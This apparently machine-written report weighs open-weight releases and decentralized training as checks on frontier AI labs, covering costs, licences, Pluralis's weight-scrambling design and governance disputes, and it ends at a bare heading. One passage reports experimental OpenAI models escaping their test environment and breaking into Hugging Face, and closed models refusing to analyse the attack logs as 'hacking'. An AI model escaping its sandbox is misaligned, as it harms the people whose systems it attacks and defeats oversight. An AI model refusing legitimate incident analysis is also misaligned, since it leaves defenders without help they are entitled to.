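# Open weights and decentralized training as checks on frontier AI labs

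## Training a model, holding it and running it

Open weights and decentralized training are two proposed ways of spreading control over artificial intelligence beyond frontier labs, the few companies that build the most capable systems, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These labs train large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to write, answer questions, produce computer code and carry out longer tasks. They keep their best models on machines they control and sell access over the internet, so anyone who builds on such a model depends on the lab's prices and its willingness to keep selling.

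The first proposal is to publish finished models so that anybody with the hardware can run them. The second is for many independent computer owners to train a model together, so that no single company needs to own all the machines. Because the proposals apply at different stages, this section first follows one model from training to use.

### From pretraining to inference

K2-Horizon suits the purpose because the team that made it, at the Institute of Foundation Models in Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, published nearly everything about it in November 2026. The largest of its six models has about 375 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

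Pretraining comes first and usually takes most of the computation. The model processes text in small pieces called tokens (a word, or part of one) and predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, then trained on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material in a stage the team calls mid-training.

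The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A standard rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total, N is the number of parameters that work on each token and D is the number of tokens. The six comes from one multiplication and one addition per parameter when the model makes its guess, plus about twice as much work to calculate the corrections. K2-Horizon has a design in which only about 23.6 billion of the parameters work on any given token. That gives 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion, or roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

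The team trained K2-Horizon on Nvidia H200s, which are GPUs, the chips that do most AI arithmetic. If each one sustained 400 trillion operations a second, around 40% of its rated peak, pretraining took about 1.5 million GPU-hours. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), an account of AI agents doing biology research, prices its own GPU time at $2.00 an hour, close to the year's median on-demand rate for the chip used in that research. At that price, K2-Horizon's pretraining would cost roughly $3 million. The H200 may rent for more, and the real utilization may have been lower, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

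That cost also covers only a run that goes right. The K2 Team restarted the pretraining of its largest model from an earlier saved state 40 times, mostly after sudden jumps in the error rate, and discarded the work done since each save. Before that, it ran small-scale experiments to choose the settings and generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. At a frontier lab, this surrounding work can cost far more than the final run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went into the final training runs of released models.

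Frontier training runs cost far more than K2-Horizon's. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected runs above $1 billion by 2027. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts a roughly tenfold rise in cost between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure, for all purposes, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

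K2-Horizon was trained on servers with eight chips each, and each server had 3.2 terabits per second of network capacity to exchange data with the others, a few thousand times that of a very good home connection. The organization that owns or rents such a cluster controls this stage. It chooses the training data, decides when the run ends, and holds the only copy of the resulting base model. The base model has most of the knowledge the finished product will have, but it still mainly continues text.

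Post-training turns a pretrained model into one people want to use. For K2-Horizon's largest model, the team trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts a task in a simulated setting, such as a search engine, and a checking program scores the outcome. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The team merged the specialists into one model and fine-tuned it on worked demonstrations. All this took 13.3 days. The fine-tuning used 330 billion tokens, about 2% of the pretraining total.

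Later-stage training is cheap enough for organizations that could never pretrain a large model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists a total of about 53,000 GPU-hours for further pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on an existing model. At $2.00 per GPU-hour, that would cost a little over $100,000, though the list leaves out tests and discarded runs. Post-training determines how a model behaves, including which requests it refuses, what tone it takes and which tasks it does well. Anyone who has the weights of a published model can post-train it, whereas the owner of a private model decides who can.

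Inference means running the trained model to produce output. K2-Horizon's largest set of weights takes up 758 gigabytes, and an H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least six H200s and in practice a full server of eight. At $2.00 per GPU-hour, that server costs $16 an hour, or nearly $12,000 a month if it runs all the time, whether one person uses it or hundreds do. Most people therefore buy inference by the token. In 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek listed its V4 Pro model at up to $3.96 per million output tokens. Sellers include both developers and hosts, which are companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. Whoever operates the machines sets the price, can read the data that passes through them, and can refuse customers.

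### What gets published

Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that customers cannot download such a model or move it to other computers, and that the developer prohibits, mediates or oversees any change to its basic behaviour.

In this report, open weights are weights that the developer has published for download, under any licence and with or without the data and code. Open source is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition of open-source software, requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share an open-source system without asking permission. For AI, it also requires the developer to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data that "a skilled person can build a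 substantially equivalent system". If the developer cannot share some of the data, it may describe that data instead.

According to the Open Source Initiative's comparison, a typical open-weight release leaves out the training code and discloses little or nothing about the training data. The recipient can run and fine-tune the model but cannot retrace how it was made. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes an experiment that nobody could run with weights alone. Researchers inserted new facts into the training data of Olmo, a model from the American non-profit Ai2, and watched the model memorize and forget them.

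Some definitions of open weights are narrower. The G7's digital and technology ministers (2026) reserve "Open Weights AI" for releases under a true open-source licence, and call those with restrictions on use "Weights Available AI". In *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, the analyst firm RedMonk used this scheme to sort 40 models that were not closed. Half fell into each of these two groups, and none counted as open source. Fully open models such as Olmo existed outside that sample, and K2-Horizon has since joined them. But when people argue about "open-source AI" as a rival to the big labs, they nearly always mean open weights.

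K2-Horizon is fully open, so a skilled person could work out how to rebuild it from its code and data, but would still need 1.5 million GPU-hours to do so.

### Many sites, or many owners

Decentralized training spreads one training run over computers that belong to independent parties. It aims to supply the GPU-hours needed for training without relying on one company's cluster. The computers exchange results over the ordinary internet, using methods that reduce how often they must communicate or how much data they send.

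Large companies use related methods for a different purpose, which is to get enough electricity. The largest training runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households. A lab that cannot get enough power at one site can spread a run across several of its data centres. OpenAI used this method, called multi-site training, for GPT-4.5, and Google used it for Gemini 1.5.

Many writers use "distributed training" for two different things, which causes confusion. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes a separate term for each. It keeps "distributed" for training across distant sites under one coordinating entity (called multi-site training here) and uses "decentralised" for runs in which a community supplies the computers and no central entity coordinates. The paper's diagram sorts runs by the number of sites and the number of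 contributing parties. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was trained at one site by one party, and GPT-4.5 was trained at many sites by one party. INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect organized in 2024, involved many sites and many parties.

The number of places where a model is trained is a poor guide to who has power over it, as GPT-4.5 shows. OpenAI coordinated the work at every site, chose the data, kept the weights, and sold access on its own terms when the run finished. Drawing electricity from several grids did not give any outsider a copy of the model or a say in its use. If anything, Kryś and colleagues expect linked data centres to help the leading companies get around their energy constraints and stay ahead.

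Their definition of "decentralised" is demanding, though. They concede that no training protocol was fully decentralized when they wrote, because somebody still had to synchronize the copies of the model, or assign the work and keep track of the machines. The looser definition used here requires only that the computers belong to independent parties. It still allows an organizer, and one who picks the data and admits the participants has considerable power too.

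### Who trains and who holds

Who trains a model and who ends up holding it are separate questions. Four combinations matter.

| Who trains | Who holds the weights | Examples | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | That company | Claude, GPT | Buy access on the company's terms |
| One company | Anyone who downloads them | Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi | Run, copy and alter the finished model |
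| Many parties | Anyone who downloads them | INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B | The same, and perhaps contribute computers to the run |
| Many parties | No one; each participant has a fragment | The design that Pluralis pursues | Contribute computers, and use the model through the network |

The models in the second row come from ordinary corporate training. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that one company pretrained on 33 trillion tokens and post-trained before putting it online for anyone to download. By the formula above, its pretraining took more than four times as much computation as K2-Horizon's. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, first offered Kimi K3 through its own services in July 2026. In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised to release the full weights by 27 July. In both cases, publication was the owner's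 choice. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall the copies, but the company has not committed itself to publishing the next model's weights.

A downloaded copy of INTELLECT-1, like a downloaded copy of Qwen, is a file of numbers that a user can run on any suitable hardware. The same is true of Covenant-72B, a larger model from a later internet-wide training run. The models differ in whose machines trained them and whose consent was needed to release them.

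Pluralis, another startup, wants many people to train a model together without any of them possessing it. Its design splits the weights among the participants so that none ever has the full set, which also means that none could run the model alone at home. The number of participants in training therefore doesn't determine whether the public can download a model. DeepSeek's model, for example, has one maker and is available to everyone.

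### Four checks on a frontier lab

Supporters of released weights and decentralized training describe both as a counterweight to the frontier labs. "Counterweight" can mean several things, and either approach may provide one but not another. The following sections assess both against four checks.

One way open weights can check a frontier lab is by limiting its prices. A lab whose customers have no alternative can charge as much as they are willing to pay. If several hosts sell access to the same open-weight model, competition pushes their price towards the cost of running it, and the lab can charge more only to the extent that its own model is better. This depends on how good the released model is, whether its licence lets hosts sell access to it, and how much hardware they have, but not on who trained it.

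A lab can also cut users off by closing an account, retiring a model that a business relies on, or leaving a country, whether by its own decision or on a government's orders. Someone with a copy of the weights can keep using the model if they have a machine to run it on or can find a host willing to serve it.

Secrecy is a separate problem, because outsiders may be unable to examine even a cheap and reliable service. Customers of a closed model see only its inputs and outputs. Outsiders who have the weights can study the model's internal workings, test it without the owner's permission and retrain it to behave differently. They will often also need the training data and code to learn why training produced that model, so this check is stronger for open-source models than for models released only as weights.

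The last check concerns who can build the next model. Labs keep improving their models, so within a year or two a downloaded copy of today's best model may be a poor substitute for what they sell. Holders of a released base model can post-train it themselves, but to replace it they must either wait for a company to release another or find the computers, data and skilled people to pretrain their own. Decentralized training is meant to help with the second option, particularly with finding the computers.

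## The case for released weights

People who think released weights are the check that matters mostly see no need to change how training works, because users can run a downloaded model whether one company or a thousand volunteers trained it. They argue that copying a model costs almost nothing, so one release supplies everyone who has the hardware, and the developer cannot take the copies back. Hosts can compete to serve the model, and outsiders can examine and modify it. In their view, labs therefore lose power over their users even if only a few companies ever train large models.

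More than 200 companies endorsed a version of this argument in July 2026, while US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. The open letter they signed, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, says that a startup or university can build on a released model without training its own or "paying frontier-model prices for every task". The signatories expected open weights to create competition among cloud companies and chip makers as well as model developers, and to free customers from depending on a single provider. They also warned that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The letter began with 25 names, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, and OpenAI and Google joined a day later. Willison (2026) counted 235 names by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*.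 Anthropic did not sign, although its *Our position on open-weights models* calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Many of the signatories earn money when people run models that someone else built. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, Together AI and Fireworks AI host models, and Nvidia sells chips. Artzi (2026) observes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia benefits if many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, sees commercial motives on the other side too, since open models may undermine the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Interested parties can still be right, so the argument deserves a step-by-step examination.

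### Copies that nobody can take back

Training K2-Horizon took many GPU-hours, but anyone with a one-gigabit connection can download its largest model in under two hours, and each further download adds nothing to the cost of training. The hardware needed to run a released model can also be modest. In October 2026 Meta published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, and *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) reports that it runs on two Mac Studios, which are Apple desktop computers. Smaller models can run on a phone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal, because the model runs on the phone.

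Some critics of open weights agree that nobody can recall a copy, and they regard this as a danger. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues against publishing the weights of the most capable systems, lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor use, limit how much each customer gets, update the safeguards, revoke access, or discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these things to a copy that someone has downloaded. That is a problem if a criminal has the copy, but it protects a business that worries about what its supplier might do.

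Some of those levers are invisible to the customer. Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that let the company silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed it after researchers objected. His complaint is less about the policy than about the company having "assumed the decision was theirs to make". Anthropic could not have worsened the answers of a model running on somebody else's machine. Konwinski co-founded Databricks, which sells tools for building on open models, and the AI search company Perplexity. Both companies signed the July letter.

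A government can also control the use of a closed model by putting pressure on the lab. In March 2026 the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened its dealings with military contractors. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who was then building open models at Ai2, discussed the case with the policy writer Dean Ball in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*. Lambert asked why anyone would let a single American company or government control their relationship to such a powerful technology. Ball said that foreign officials already fear that a US president in a dispute with a country such as Brazil could switch off public services that run on American closed models. He called open weights "the insurance policy". Lambert has since left Ai2, writes a subscription newsletter on open models and wants to build institutions for them, so he too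 has something to gain if donors and readers accept the case for them.

The best concrete example comes from July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the attack with leading closed models, which refused to analyse the logs because their safeguards treated the work as hacking. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The article's author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models, and we can't tell from one incident how often this happens. But the closed models refused when Hugging Face needed them, and a model whose rules it could control was good enough for the job.

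The legal position is less clear than the technical one. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) notes that the terms for the first three generations of Google's open Gemma models allowed the company to restrict use remotely. Google dropped those terms for Gemma 4. A developer with such a clause cannot delete weights from someone else's computer, but it could perhaps pressure a law-abiding company into deleting them. Lambert adds that courts have not tested many of these licences.

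### Competition and inspection

Most customers will never run a large model themselves, so for them the argument depends on companies that host models. The World Economic Forum article cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers account for about 88% of American businesses' use of language models through paid interfaces. Open weights let other companies enter that market without training their own models. Activant Capital, also an investor, cites a report from the hosting company Baseten that customers leave closed services because of prices and usage limits, and because they can't own the weights or audit changes to the model. Baseten hears from customers who left, so its report may not represent those who stayed.

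A new host can sell access to a model only if the licence allows it. DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 use the MIT licence, which lets anyone do so. For Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open, which are among the best releases, an inference service needs a separate agreement with the developer once its revenue passes $20 million, according to Lambert's lecture. Small hosts can still compete freely, but the hosts most able to take business from a large lab must negotiate with the developer.

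Adapting a released model is now routine. Activant Capital names Cursor, Perplexity, Notion and Shopify as users of fine-tuned models, and says Notion cut its response time from two seconds to 350 milliseconds. Inspection is more limited because it often needs the training data as well as the weights. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

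### What a fallback is worth

Suppose all of this holds, and many people can run, rent and alter a good model. It does not follow automatically that they have checked anyone's power. The inference works best for a customer deciding whether to stay with a lab. Let V be the monthly value of the lab's model to that customer, W the value of the best released model and c the cost of using the released one. The customer will stay only if the lab's price p satisfies

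p ≤ c + (V − W)

If a closed model is worth $100 a month to a customer, and an open one is worth $80 and costs $10 to use, the open model would leave the customer $70 better off. The lab can therefore charge at most $30 for the closed model. Without the open model, it could charge up to $100. The open model also limits what customers lose if the lab cuts them off. A customer paying $25 would fall from a net benefit of $75 to one of $70, rather than to nothing. The lab has to account for this option even if the customer has never downloaded the open model. This is the strongest point in the case for released weights, because it explains how they could restrain a lab that keeps nearly all its customers.

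This protection depends on how close the released model comes to the closed one. If the released model in the same example were worth only $30, the lab could charge $80, and the customer who pays $25 would lose $55 of benefit when cut off. Mozilla puts released models about four months behind closed ones, but how much that lag matters varies greatly from job to job. The protection also depends on how hard it is to switch. In the conversation with Ball, Lambert said that a hugely capable set of weights "almost doesn't matter" to people who lack the surrounding software, hardware and expertise to make a working product from it. Hosts can supply the hardware and some of the expertise, but the customer still has to rebuild whatever it had fitted around the old model.

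Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues in the company's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that safety comes from a balance of power, in which people and institutions with competing interests check each other. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win unfairly in court, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He applies the same reasoning to hacking and business. The worst case, in his view, is leading labs "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves", because nothing else could then check the resulting system.

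Meta has its own reasons to want cheap and plentiful models. It makes its money from advertising, so it loses little if the price of its rivals' main product collapses. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* puts Meta's advertising revenue at $59.36 billion in one quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that the company was also trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

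Zuckerberg's lawyer example leaves out the most likely case, in which everyone has some of the technology and a few have much more. As PPC Land points out, he compares only a world where one party has it with a world where everyone does. Two litigants with lawyers of very different quality are better off than if only one had a lawyer, but the contest is still uneven. Meta itself now has a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, alongside the weaker one it gives away.

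Released weights also do little about Zuckerberg's own worst case. A fallback restrains a lab because the lab wants to keep its customers, but a lab that keeps its best model private and uses it for its own research or trading has no customers for that model to lose. Zuckerberg seems to see this difficulty. He worries that a self-improving AI could get a hundred times more out of each unit of electricity and so outweigh everyone else combined. His answer is that Meta and other companies must build enough computing capacity to devote most of it to ordinary people's goals. Those people would mainly use Meta's service, which would offer a free basic level and auction extra capacity. Open weights are part of this plan, but most people would still be customers of a large company.

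A release can even help a lab keep rivals out. Willison (2026) quotes an email that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent to the company's board in October 2022 and that emerged in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. Altman wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 for consumer hardware before a competitor did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models, and added that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The release would have made that model available to anyone, but might have reduced the number of organizations that went on to build the next one. The email shows what Altman hoped for, and releases may not actually have this effect. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) offers some evidence against it, reporting that since 2023 the number of organizations creating open-weight models has grown faster than the number creating closed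 ones.

### Refusing a supplier and shaping what comes next

Altman's plan works only because the power to refuse a supplier is different from the power to shape what gets built. Released weights clearly give people the power to refuse. Their strongest contribution among the four checks is therefore protection against being cut off. They also restrain prices where the released model is close enough in quality and its licence lets hosts compete. They let people properly inspect the finished model, but show much less about how it was made. The argument is weakest on the remaining check, the ability to build the next model.

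*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) goes further, crediting open releases with giving more people meaningful influence over how AI is "developed, evaluated, and governed". This is plainly right for evaluation, but in development it applies only to post-training, because whoever did the pretraining has already chosen the design and the languages the model handles well. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) calls part of this advantage "infrastructural power", defined as control over what becomes open, when, and on what conditions, and a company can hold a great deal of it while giving its models away.

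Lambert conceded the point two years before the Harvard lecture. In *Why I build open language models*, published in Interconnects in October 2024, he wrote that openness is obviously good for reducing concentration of power, but that "control is not democratized because few organizations have the resources to partake". In his account, fully open models like Ai2's let the public see what decisions are made and adjust to them.

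Konwinski goes furthest, and his essay is mainly about this other kind of power. He fears a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do the most advanced work only by joining one of a few secretive companies. Universities produced many of the ideas behind modern AI but, he says, now have almost no access to the most advanced systems. A downloaded model would let university scientists study the labs' past results, but not train a new frontier model, which costs billions of dollars. He therefore asks for a research commons with frontier-scale computing, paid for by governments, philanthropists and willing companies. Even the July letter's signatories, who had reason to present open weights as sufficient, asked policymakers to expand startups' and researchers' access to computing power and to invest in shared training data and tools. Konwinski admits that even a well-funded commons would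 not match the largest labs' budgets, but hopes that having less money will push its researchers towards ideas the labs have overlooked.

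## The case for decentralized training

Konwinski's research commons would last only as long as governments, philanthropists and companies kept paying for it. Supporters of decentralized training see the same weakness in released weights, because people who can't train their own models depend on others to keep releasing them.

The argument for decentralized training starts from the fact that each open-weight release depends on one organization's decision, and that organization may decide differently next time. It also chose the training data, the behaviour to reward and what to leave out, and everyone who downloads the model inherits those choices. Downloaded models also become outdated. A lasting check on the labs therefore requires a means of producing new models that no single party can withdraw. Few people could buy a frontier cluster, but many own a GPU or two that they could pool.

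### Gifts and patrons

Pluralis has made this case most fully, mainly in essays by its founder, Alexander Long. Long wrote in *A Third Path* (2025) that "there is no open-source AI" today, because outsiders cannot change the data behind Meta's Llama models or help develop the next one. This claim was too sweeping even then, because it overlooked Ai2's fully open Olmo models. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) presents such releases as a step beyond open weights, and they do answer the complaint that developers' choices are hidden. But people who read Olmo's training data had no say in what went into it, and they would need a cluster to try something different.

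Others share Pluralis's complaint. An essay from OpenUK, a British organization for open technology, describes every capable open-weight model as "a corporate release with a permissive licence attached". Yichuan Zhang, who runs the AI company Boltzbit, argues that people can now easily use a model but can rarely make one (Zhang (2026), in *The democratization of AI stopped at the wrong layer*).

Cheap models would not reassure Long either. He points out that the price of kerosene fell from 26 cents a gallon to 5 over about thirty years while Standard Oil took over the market. He expects the companies that already control distribution to win in AI, because people will use whichever model comes with their existing software. If he is right, low prices are poor evidence that power is spread widely.

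Grants can also pay for open models. Pluralis' *Article 2* discusses BLOOM, a grant-funded model that a coalition of 1,000 researchers trained for about €3 million and released in full. Pluralis objects that funders can dictate the research, and that a grant pays for one model rather than a succession of them.

Most of the people making this case have a financial interest in it. Pluralis raised $7.6 million from investors led by Union Square Ventures and CoinFund. CoinFund's chief executive, Jake Brukhman, argues in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Fair Observer, 2026) that developers of open models are subsidizing the whole industry and will stop, citing Alibaba's recent closed models as an early sign. He also writes that Pluralis trained its 8-billion-parameter model on "thousands" of GPUs, but *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), Pluralis's own account of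 the run, reports 330 contributor machines. Gensyn is building a market for computing power, and Covenant AI, which trained Covenant-72B, earned its income in cryptocurrency tokens. The startups Prime Intellect and Nous Research have also organized internet-wide runs.

### Paying the people who train

Gensyn's *GPT@home* takes its inspiration from Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers. During the COVID pandemic, people lent it 2 million devices, which gave it fifteen times the processing power of the largest supercomputer. Yet the cluster that trained Meta's Llama 405B had about seven times Folding@home's peak processing power. Volunteers pay for their own hardware and electricity, which limits how much computing power they will contribute.

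Payment can attract a large amount of computing hardware. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long 2024) estimates that Bitcoin miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while the 350,000 H100 GPUs that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw about 0.24 gigawatts. Mining machines can't train language models, so the comparison shows only how much equipment people will buy and run when it pays.

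Releasing a model's weights gives up the obvious way to fund its training, which is to charge for access. Competition among hosts protects customers, but it also leaves no surplus to repay the cost of training. Economists would call the model "non-excludable", meaning that its makers cannot keep out people who don't pay.

Pluralis considered and rejected paying contributors a fixed rate for each operation. The organizer would need a lot of money upfront, which would again make training depend on a wealthy backer. Contributors would also have no reason to care whether the model was any good, and some might submit random numbers that passed the checks. The company wants to pay them with a share of the model instead. Shares would depend on the amount of verified work, with more for people who join early, when nobody knows how the model will turn out. Users would buy single-use credentials, and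 the network would return each spent credential to the trainers to sell again. If a model earned $10 million above its running costs, someone with a 1% share would receive $100,000.

This replaces one large funder with many small investors, who pay for electricity now and may get nothing back. Pluralis thinks the risk is useful because it makes contributors judge which models people will want. But the scheme fails if anyone can copy the weights.

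Another way to pay for training is through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that issues new tokens, called TAO, to the teams that run projects on it. Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B there and still published the weights. The buyers of the token bear the cost, so the funding probably lasts only as long as they think the token is worth having.

### A model that no participant can assemble

Pluralis's answer to copying is the unextractable protocol model, described in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026). A language model is a chain of layers, each of which does arithmetic on a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. The design cuts this chain into consecutive stages and gives each participant one. Several participants hold copies of each stage, so the model stays intact if some of them leave.

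Splitting the model into stages doesn't by itself stop a cheat from collecting all of it. The cheat could copy one stage, leave, rejoin under a new name and copy another. Suppose there are S stages with R copies of each, the cheat controls a share p of the computers, and the network assigns places at random in each of T rounds. The chance of collecting every stage is roughly (pRT)^S while that number is small, and it approaches 1 as T grows.

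The defence is to keep changing the weights in ways that cancel out. Let V be the last block of weights in one stage and U the first block in the next. The holder of V generates a random invertible matrix M and shares it with the holder of U. They then make the replacements

V → VM and U → M⁻¹U

and delete M. Because (VM)(M⁻¹U) = VU, the whole model gives the same output as before. Single numbers show the effect. If V is 3 and U is 4, their product is 12. With M = 2, V becomes 6 and U becomes 2, and the product is still 12. But a cheat who copied the old V and later copied the new U would get 3 × 2 = 6, which is wrong.

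In a real model, M is a matrix with millions of entries, and the network applies a new one every round. To match stages from different rounds, the cheat needs the product of all the matrices used in between. Participants see the latest matrix, so newcomers must wait two rounds before starting work. Language models also have connections that carry numbers around each layer's main calculation, and these tie every stage to both of its neighbours. The cheat therefore has to collect all the stages within three consecutive rounds, and the chance of that is about (T − 2)(3pR)^S.

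With 32 stages, ten copies of each, a million rounds and a cheat who controls 0.1% of the computers, this probability is about 2 in 10⁴³. The same cheat would almost certainly succeed against a model that was split but never altered. The protection weakens quickly as the cheat's share of the computers grows. Someone with 10% would have about a one-in-four chance in any three rounds, and would soon succeed unless the network also kept each computer at one stage, as Long and colleagues recommend.

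The method was tested on small models. After 10,000 changes, Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters predicted text as well as before, as long as the system kept a high-precision copy of the weights. Making a change every 30 seconds increased response time by about 3% and memory use by 10%. In training, GPT-2 models of three sizes learned as well with random rotations as without them, but training failed with the most distorting matrices.

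The researchers also tested what a thief could gain by joining stages of a 1-billion-parameter Llama from different rounds. The resulting model performed about as well as one with random weights, and repairing it to a set standard took at least 60% of the computation needed to reach that standard from scratch. This is good evidence that mismatched stages are worth little, but all of it comes from simulations on a single machine, and the security analysis assumes that most participants are honest. The method also doesn't stop customers from training a rival model on the answers they buy.

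### What the design gives up

Long describes the inability to see the full weights as the "single compromise" needed to secure every benefit of open source. That compromise is large, because most of the benefits in the previous section come from having a copy of the weights.

No rival host can undercut the network on price, since only the network can run the model. The network would still compete with other models, but to a customer it resembles a closed model with many shareholders. Long promises that decentralized training will guarantee access, and a network with no owner might be harder to shut off than a lab's service. But the user needs other people to keep hosting every stage.

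Such models are also harder to inspect. Pluralis accepts that people may reasonably say they are not open source, but argues that open data and code matter more than open weights because they guard against a developer who has poisoned the model. Long and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their method prevents outsiders from examining or disabling the weights.

Open weights and decentralized training can conflict. A network that withholds its weights to fund payments to contributors does not add to the models that people can download. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B avoid this conflict because their makers published the weights, but their successors will need another source of money.

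### Who decides in an actual run

The patronage argument also assumes that if many people train a model, many people control it. *Democratising AI*, by Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, distinguishes several meanings of democratizing AI, including wider use, wider participation in development, shared profits and shared governance. A project can achieve one without the others.

Pluralis describes its approach as producing models "owned by the collective". Its largest run by tokens processed, Pluralis-8B, took place in May and June 2026, and anyone with suitable hardware could apply to join. Pluralis chose the architecture, the training data and the software. It also ran the single admission service that set the hardware requirements, assigned each newcomer to a stage and checked that it was using an unmodified copy of the company's program. The service could also expel a participant by not renewing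 a credential. Pluralis let in about 60 outside machines at a time, and 404 of the 612 internet addresses that applied never got in.

Pluralis also kept the most important jobs. It ran the first and last stages of the model and did all the averaging that kept the copies of each stage in sync, while outsiders could hold only the five middle stages. Pluralis supplied roughly 56% of the computing power during the steadiest part of the run, based on the capacity figures that Avraham and colleagues give for each stage and assuming that its machines in the middle stages matched the others. The company's dashboard had shown its share at 92% as the run was opening to the public.

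There were good engineering reasons for this, since an unreliable machine in the wrong place can spoil everyone's work and an open network attracts saboteurs. Avraham and colleagues say that the run "was not decentralized". They also claim in the abstract that no single party ever possesses the full weights, which is harder to accept. No single machine held them all, but Pluralis had machines in every stage and saved regular checkpoints, so the company could have assembled the whole model. The published settings for the run include no weight-changing step. Contributors could not assemble the model because Pluralis kept the first and last parts of it.

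One way to test who holds power in a training run is to ask whose departure would end it. When many contributors left Pluralis-8B at once, about two-thirds of the way through, training faltered briefly and recovered. Pluralis could have continued more slowly without any contributors, since it had at least four machines in every stage and had trained alone for the first 5,000 steps. But its own departure would have ended the run, so by the standard of the patronage argument, a single party could still withdraw the means of production.

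According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, participants' machines passed work directly to one another in a 13-billion-parameter training run in September 2026, whereas centralized programs had previously carried it between stages. This removes one dependence on the operator but doesn't affect who picks the data. For that, Pluralis relies on choice among projects, in which designers propose models and contributors contribute their computers to the ones they like. Large owners of hardware would then have more influence than people with one gaming PC.

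Connecting participants through a token can lead to disputes over control and money, as it did on Bittensor. Covenant AI left the network in April 2026, months after training Covenant-72B with more than 70 contributors. Its founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor "decentralization theatre" (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). According to Unchained, Dare accused the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling its three-part governing body, suspending the token payments that were Covenant's income, and selling large amounts of the network's token, TAO, to pressure the team.

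Steeves denied that he could suspend the payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. He also said that his recent sales came to less than 1% of his holdings, according to crypto.jobs' *Bittensor Co-Founder Addresses Governance Concerns Following Covenant AI Departure* (2026). If the sales were as large as Dare claimed, those holdings must be enormous. *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* reports that Covenant itself sold 37,000 TAO, worth about $10.2 million, when it left. Outsiders can't easily settle who was right about the payments. Still, a team that had trained a model on many people's computers believed that one man could cut off its income, and a similar fear makes people want alternatives to the frontier labs.

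Because Covenant had published Covenant-72B's weights, its staff or anyone else could keep building on that model after Covenant left. Contributors who fell out with the operator of an unextractable model could take the public code, but they would have to restart training from scratch.

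## The case that neither is enough

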